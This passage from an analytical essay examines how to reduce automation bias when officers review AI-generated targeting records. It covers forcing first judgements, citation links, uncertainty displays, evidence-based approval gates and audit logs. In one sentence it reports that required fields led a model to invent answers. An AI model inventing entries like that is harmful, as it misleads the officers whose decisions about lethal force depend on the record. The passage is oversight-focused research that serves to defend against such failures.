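According to *AI Watchdog*, committing to a judgement first reduces automation bias more reliably than explanations do, at least when people make a single decision with AI advice. But in a study of 373 people who judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, three forcing procedures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. Judging violence risk resembles targeting in that the evidence is incomplete and errors can be lethal, so this failure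 deserves at least as much weight as the successes on easier tasks.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the forcing procedures that reduced overreliance most in earlier research were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. Officers who find a step cumbersome may enter 0.5 every time to get past it.

A procedure can also make people reject good advice. Suppose a model recommends listing 1,000 buildings and is right about 900 of them. With invented rates, a forced first judgement might change the results like this:

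| | Recommendation shown at once | Judgement first |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian buildings that officers wrongly list | 80 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Military buildings that officers wrongly hold | 18 of 900 | 90 of 900 |
| All errors | 98 | 140 |
| Buildings to check, at two hours each | 38 (76 hours) | 140 (280 hours) |

Overreliance falls from 80% to 50%, yet the officers make more errors overall. The procedure could still be worth using, because it keeps 30 more civilian buildings off the list in exchange for about 200 extra hours of checking. A trial needs to report both overreliance and accuracy, because overreliance alone would hide the extra errors and checking time, and accuracy alone would make the procedure look like a failure. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* defines appropriate reliance as accepting good advice and rejecting bad advice, so a trial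 also needs to include both good and bad advice.

One way to limit the extra work is to require a first judgement only when the decisive source is old, when two rows conflict, or when the case falls in a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters because a record like the one reported for Minab could appear to have no conflicts.

### Making conflicts and sources easier to check

*AI Watchdog* reviews five studies with 731 people, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the task alone. This is the best argument for tying each sentence to a row of the evidence table. An officer who has to search a long imagery report for a fence may find it quicker to trust the model, but checking takes almost no effort if one click opens the image with the fence outlined.

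In a 2025 question-answering experiment with a language model, Kim and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when the response listed sources (*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*). The sources were links, with no explanation of how they supported the answer. This does not necessarily contradict the experiment by Ding and colleagues, in which even random citations raised trust, because trust and reliance on wrong answers are different measures, as PaperTrail also showed. Useful links can reduce reliance on wrong answers without reducing trust.

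Kim and colleagues also found that people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained visible inconsistencies. This supports highlighting contradictions only indirectly, because conflicting records aren't necessarily faulty in the way a self-contradictory explanation is. The rows on Building 12 conflict because they are 12 years apart, and both may be right. The mark should therefore give the reason for the conflict, such as "newer source disagrees". It also has to be fairly rare, because if 700 of 1,000 records carried it, it would help officers choose what to check about as little as the grade B2 does.

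The Laboratory for Analytic Sciences has tried both ideas with intelligence analysts. In *SummShaper*, Harrison, Evans and colleagues built a tool that numbers every sentence of a document and has a language model cite those numbers in its summary. When an analyst clicks a citation, the software scrolls to the source sentence and draws a line between the two.

Five analysts each read five summaries and wrote comments. The researchers had planted two false statements in each of three summaries, for example that a programme would build an AI able to predict geopolitical events with 90% accuracy. Analysts mentioned such errors "in many instances", but the report doesn't say how many they caught out of a possible 30 (six statements, five readers). No comparison group read the summaries without links, and some of the planted claims were odd enough to arouse suspicion anyway. The study shows that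 analysts can use the tool, but not that links help them find errors.

The comments are more useful for design. One analyst liked the links but found the summary harder to read with them. Another had trouble telling which source supported which part of a sentence. Some suggested hiding the sources until a reader asks for them. That would make the page cleaner, but few people open sources, and a key explaining probability words did little to help readers when it was behind a link. A reasonable compromise is to keep the row number and date visible and put the full passage behind a click. Long sentences with several sources should be split into short ones.

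*Developing visual conventions for explainable LLM outputs in intelligence analysis summaries* (Planchart) describes a second project with the laboratory, in which designers looked for visual ways to show uncertainty in model-written summaries. They made about 150 sketches and kept eight conventions that were easy to read, worked on existing screens, and could be grasped at a glance and understood better on inspection. Analysts voted on the designs and preferred simple ones, such as strikethrough for rejected content and transparency for weakened claims. The team also checked that the colours had enough contrast to meet accessibility rules.

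In *Addressing Uncertainty in LLM Outputs for Trust Calibration*, Armstrong, Anderson and colleagues also propose a validation system with three virtual agents and present four prototypes, of which one is an interactive simulation and three are narrated videos. The published descriptions report the analysts' preferences, but no test of whether the eight signs led to better decisions. People can like a display and still misread it, as happened with the Cochrane table.

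Using text transparency to show uncertainty looks particularly risky for targeting, because readers can easily skip a faded sentence, and the most uncertain sentence about Building 12 is "a school may occupy it". Readers may also skip struck-through text, which is a problem if the model crosses out something true. The designers distinguished uncertainty in the intelligence from uncertainty in the model's summary, but a single shade of grey can't show both.

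### Does a completed form speed up routine approval?

All of these changes depend on somebody having time to review the record. The Building 12 template has about 14 fields, so an officer with 14 seconds per target would have one second for each, enough to see that it has an entry but not to judge whether the entry is right. A completed form could then make approval faster and easier to defend even if nobody has checked the entries.

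At a congressional hearing on September 16, 2026, witnesses raised a broader version of this objection, warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists speakers from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. The hearing covered military AI in general, not templates, but a form that officers approve without reading would be a clear case of what the witnesses feared.

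Some critics think no output format could be good enough. A joint statement on Access Now's *AI Action Summit* page calls on companies and states to stop providing AI for the military "kill chain", including decision-support systems and large language models. It describes AI-accelerated warfare as a means of "rubber-stamping killing at speed and at scale" and holds that no technical or procedural fix can currently prevent the consequences. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) traces the problem partly to workflows that depend on incomplete or outdated data. If so, a better layout at the end of the process would come too late to fix that part of the problem.

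Prose leaves even less to check than a structured form. After reports that AI-enabled strikes had killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, the US department responsible said it could not determine whether AI had been used, according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*. A stored form recording the model's version, the sources, the officer's first estimate and the time of approval would have settled that question. The approval times would also expose routine approval, since 200 approvals in an hour leave an average of 18 seconds for each.

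A form can also stop an approval, which a paragraph can't. Software could refuse to pass a target while a critical field is empty. But a simple check for empty fields invites people to type anything, just as required fields led GPT-5.5 to invent answers. The gate needs evidence from outside the model's text:

| Critical field | What should open the gate | What should not |
|---|---|---|
| Last observation | A date that software reads from the image record | A date that the model wrote |
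| Civilian listings | An entry in the search log | "None known" |
| Conflicting rows | A named officer's written reason | A ticked box |
| Gap that could change the decision | The result of the check, or a signed override | "Further intelligence would increase confidence" |

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a targeting tool in which users confirm or reject additional data before the tool uses it to check for nearby civilian sites. A person therefore decides whether to accept each piece of added data, although a user in a hurry can click "confirm" without examining it.

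A staff can use the method of Harrison and colleagues to test whether its reviewers are doing this. It could insert 20 fictional records, each with a visible flaw such as a decisive source from 2014, among 1,000 real ones, and have software remove the fictional records before anyone could act on them. If reviewers approved 12 of the 20, they would be missing about 60% of such flaws, with a 95% interval of 39% to 78%. The staff would need to repeat the test with subtler flaws, because reviewers soon learn to recognize the planted ones.

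Commanders could still order staff to override the gate, as they reportedly bypassed the warnings before the Minab strike. The log should therefore record who set the pace and how long each reviewer had. Otherwise, the officer who had 14 seconds to decide will be blamed for a bad approval.
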